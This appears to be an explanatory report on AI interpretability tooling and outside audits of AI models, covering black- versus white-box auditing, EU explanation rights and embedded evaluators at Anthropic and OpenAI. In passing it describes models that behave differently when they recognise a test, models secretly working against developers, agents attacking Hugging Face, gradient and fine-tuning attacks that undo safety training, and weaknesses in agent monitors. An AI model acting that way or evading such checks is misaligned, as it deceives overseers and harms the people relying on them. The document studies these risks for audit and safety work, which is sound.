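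*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that makes the labels of SAE features easier to check in models that classify texts. For each feature, it shows texts that activate it, and users can type in their own to see whether the feature responds. A user who sees a label such as "sports statistics" can quickly find out whether the feature also responds to election statistics. The tool also shows which mistakes the classifier makes on texts that activate the feature and how the feature's strength relates to the predicted class.

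Language models can do some of the slowest work, such as sorting the features of an attribution graph into named groups. Patel and colleagues automated this step with a program that has GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts and then group the descriptions. Running it costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585.

The program found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 test questions. One such question is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the intermediate step is Texas. Suppressing these groups in Gemma-2-2B made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

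For 15 graphs, Patel and colleagues also compared the program's groups with groups made by people. In one test, a language model had to pick out texts that activate a group's features, using only a description of the group. It was right 81.8% of the time for the human groups and about 82% for automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, the language model had to pick out a feature's description, and it scored 81–83% for the automatic groups against 66.6% for the human ones. This test favours the program, which formed its groups from the same descriptions. Since language models did all the scoring, neither test shows that a person would find the automatic groups as useful as the human ones.

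Automation also makes larger searches possible. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of completions of Wikipedia sentences, which would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand, at one to two hours each. They had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting the graphs were and reviewed ten by hand. Two of the ten seemed worth reporting. In one, the text said that a highway began to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

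Experts are still needed to catch what the program misses. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about, such as the separate features for final digits. It also ignores each feature's layer and position and the arrows between features, all of which people use to interpret a graph. A beginner might not realise that a group labelled "addition" combines two different calculations.

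AI agents can run experiments as well as label results. CHIVE's investigator, for example, edited prompts and counted the replies. An agent can also write the code for activation patching, so the user doesn't need to know how to program it. But agents in AuditBench often failed to use good evidence, so the user needs to recognise when an agent has stopped too early or followed the wrong lead. Lin and Chanin ask Neuronpedia contributors to use AI as "a copilot, not the director".

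Someone still has to decide which question to ask, which comparison is fair and what result would prove the explanation wrong. These decisions often involve several people. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and distinguished those who build models, those who look for faults in them and those who use them. The practitioners described interpretability as something these groups negotiate. At a lender, for example, an engineer may know how to test whether the postcode affects decisions, but may need a loan officer to point out that the distance to a branch reveals nearly the same information.

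## Do outside auditors and affected people need inside access?

The engineer in that example has the model, and the loan officer can ask the engineer. People outside the lender see only what the lender or the law lets them see, and they want explanations for different purposes.

| Reader | What they want to know | What usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What caused a fault and how to remove it | Internals, training data and the means to retrain the model |
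| Outside auditor | Whether the model causes harm, or could do so under attack or after further training | Records of its decisions and many queries; for some tests, gradients or further training |
| Regulator | Whether the company has obeyed the law | Documents, test results and the power to demand more |
| Person refused a loan | Why it happened, whether it was lawful and what would change it | A short, accurate statement about their own case, and somebody independent who can check it |

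The developer clearly benefits from inside access, and the applicant could do little with it. Most of the dispute concerns the auditor.

### The case against black-box audits

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading models could usually do little more than send prompts. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that inside access would let auditors attack a model more effectively, train it further and interpret its workings. Only interpretation depends on explanation methods, because auditors can judge the results of attacks and further training from the model's outputs, without understanding its activations.

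An attack is an input designed to make the model fail. An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which small changes to the input would push the model furthest towards a harmful output, make those changes and repeat. This works very well on images, but on text the gradients can only suggest which tokens to swap. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They still want auditors to use both black-box and gradient-based attacks, because gradient searches find strings of apparent gibberish that no person would think of trying.

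Outside auditors without access to a model's gradients can sometimes use another model's instead. Researchers have designed attacks on open-weight models that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But if such an attack fails, the auditor can't tell whether the target is robust or just different from the model used to design the attack.

With inside access, an auditor can also attack a model's activations directly. Casper and colleagues argue that withstanding such attacks gives stronger assurance, because some failures are easier to trigger this way than through text. But a failure under such an attack doesn't prove that the model is dangerous in use, because the attack, like strong steering, may put the model into a state that no real input could produce.

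Auditors can train a model further to test for abilities that its earlier training has hidden. Several studies found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. An auditor who repeats this learns what the model could do if someone stole its weights, or if the developer let customers fine-tune it.

The argument for interpretation is weaker. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Prompts can only produce examples for or against. They argue that if a classifier could not predict from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. That is correct if the classifier is good enough, but a capable language model will probably represent a political view that the user has just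 stated. The classifier would then succeed without showing whether the model uses that view, as with the postcode in h2.

They argue separately for access to documents and training data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. An auditor with only the finished model, even with all its weights, would have no direct way to find this material.

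### O'Neil's reply from audit practice

*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, responds to the five limits of black-box audits that Casper and colleagues list. O'Neil's company audits algorithms from outside.

| Limit according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can try every input, so auditors rely on rules of thumb and miss unusual failures, such as those that a hidden trigger causes | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
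| Auditors can't study parts separately, such as a filter that blocks some requests | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results depend on the chosen queries; a system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the tests can train it to pass | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
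| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense; auditors should test for harm instead |
| The audit gives little help with repairs | True, but repair is a different job, and an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for faults that are easy to fix |

O'Neil is right that auditors can measure many important harms from outputs. Suppose an auditor has a lender's records for 1,000 applicants from the postcode group and 1,000 from outside it, with similar incomes and repayment histories. If the lender approved 45% of the first group and 60% of the second, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. The lender has treated the groups differently, and inspecting the hidden layer could not change that finding. Auditors can use the same approach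 to detect unequal error rates, wrongly refused benefits and medical systems that give some patients too little care.

Her example is a system from the health company Optum that treated Black patients badly. It used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Researchers discovered the harm by comparing the system's scores with patients' health records. To explain it, they needed to know what the system was trained to predict, which is a fact about its design rather than about any particular weight.

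However, this kind of audit requires historical data, which O'Neil gets from companies that cooperate or from regulators who insist on it. A member of the public who can only query the model through a chat window has neither these records nor the race or income data needed to compare groups.

Historical data also can't cover a model that nobody has used yet, or a failure that has never happened. A bank makes thousands of similar decisions, so its past decisions are a good guide to its usual behaviour. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone attack a power grid has no such history, and one failure could cause serious harm. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different systems in mind. O'Neil's argument is strongest for systems that make many similar decisions, and Casper and colleagues' for rare failures of general-purpose models.

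*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position in between, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. With this access, auditors can examine any type of model, test a system before release and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for language models, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

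### Which claims the later experiments test

Pando, CHIVE and AuditBench test Casper and colleagues' claim that interpretability tools help auditors diagnose a model. They offer weak support for it. Tools that read activations added nothing in CHIVE, gradients helped only a little in Pando, and the best overall tool in AuditBench did not need access to internals. The clearest evidence for inside access still comes from Anthropic's auditing game, where NLAs helped agents find a hidden motive.

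None of these experiments measured what an auditor gains from gradient-based attacks or from training a model further. Anyone who cites them to argue that auditors don't need white-box access therefore answers only part of the case for it.

They don't fully support O'Neil either. The auditors in AuditBench had no historical records, and the most successful outside methods needed more than an ordinary chat window. Her claim that explanations are almost always nonsense is also too strong, because some heatmaps and self-explanations have helped people predict a model's answers. But she is right that an auditor who can measure a harm directly doesn't need an explanation to establish that it exists.

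### What a refused applicant can demand

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. When a company makes an important decision about someone entirely by automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 lets them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, an introductory passage that is not binding. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the binding articles also created that right.

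Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 partly to avoid this disagreement. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, challenge it and get a better result next time. Telling the applicant how repaying a loan would have changed the decision can help with all three, without requiring the lender to reveal its model.

The EU's Court of Justice came close to this view in February 2025, in the case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must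 give it to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain "high-risk" systems, including credit-scoring systems, to make decisions about them. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it can apply when a human made the final decision. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender that bought its model from another company may therefore have to explain a decision without ever having had access to the model's weights.

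Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, applicants may not be able to rely on it with confidence before then, but the GDPR rights already apply.

Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box counterfactual techniques don't reliably identify what caused a decision, and they want auditors to use white-box methods to get accurate explanations. But checking a counterfactual statement only requires changing the fact and querying the model again. The applicant can't do this alone, so they need an authority or expert who can query the right version of the model.

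Regulators can demand more. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, they can get the documentation and datasets for a high-risk system. They can get its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests based on the documentation and data, or found them insufficient. Starting with those tests fits the evidence on explanations reasonably well, since tests that take less effort often answer the question.

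### Access without handing over the weights

A developer can let auditors examine a model's internals without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this, each with its own weaknesses.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Auditors use the model in a secure room or on the developer's computers | Costly; the developer controls the building and the equipment |
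| Secure interface | Auditors run their own calculations remotely on the developer's servers | The interface may omit a needed function, or return enough numbers to reconstruct the weights |
| Queries run by the developer | Auditors write tests on a mock model and mock data, then the developer runs them on the real ones | Auditors must trust that the developer ran the right test on the right model |

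Keeping the weights on a server doesn't always keep them secret. In the loan model, suppose the interface returned s = x1 + x2 − 1, the number that goes into the ReLU. With all three facts set to 0, s is −1. Setting only x1 or only x2 to 1 raises it to 0, and setting only x3 to 1 leaves it at −1. These four queries reveal every weight going into h1. Conversely, giving an auditor a small selection of weights from a large model probably carries little risk. Casper and colleagues therefore propose having somebody settle disputes about particular requests instead of applying one rule to all of them.

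They also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors for on-site visits to nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Staff may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

Attackers can still target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, uses six levels of confidentiality and restricts its most sensitive information to small groups, according to its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they saw nothing sensitive.

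The risk of relying on the developer's tools gets less attention than the risk of leaks. In Anthropic's auditing game, success depended on which data the SAE was trained on and which layer the NLA read. A developer could therefore supply a working tool, report every result honestly and still leave the auditor unable to find the problem. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing the layer and training data themselves, and by first testing the tool on a model with a planted behaviour. Neither requires a copy of the weights, so a developer can't easily refuse either step on security grounds.

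### What European rules require of developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models before release. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

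After release, signatories also promise some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. This list does not include activations or gradients. Signatories can provide access through an interface, on their premises or on hardware they supply. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without explaining what this means in practice.

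The European Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the Act. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access through interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators could watch models during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

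Negotiations soon turned to publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports.

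Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

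Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. An investigator needs to know how a model is built to use RelP or to decide which activations to patch, unless the developer provides tools that handle those details. An evaluator who has an office, a company laptop and the right to question staff may therefore still be unable to carry out an independent white-box audit.

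METR's published reviews show how much access can vary, even between reviews of the same company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an older agreement that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR also had extensive non-public data. It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

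That disagreement is useful, and METR could hardly have supported it with public information. But readers can check only part of the reasoning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

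OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 16 November 2026, it announced longer engagements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can get, depending on their task, source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved at different stages of training.

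Each organisation has a narrow assignment, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out with extracts from the announcements:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
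- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

Critics say this falls short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

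Lack of time can limit an audit as much as lack of access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after their July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

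Outsiders have already found faults by working inside companies. METR reported in October that two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Testing such safeguards around the models doesn't require reading activations. No evaluator in the embedded programmes appears to have published a finding based on a model's activations or gradients.

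Goodfire may be the first to do so, since it specialises in interpretability. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its business ties also complicate its role as an independent auditor. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites reports that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire's managers reportedly preferred to stay independent so they could sell their technology to several AI developers.
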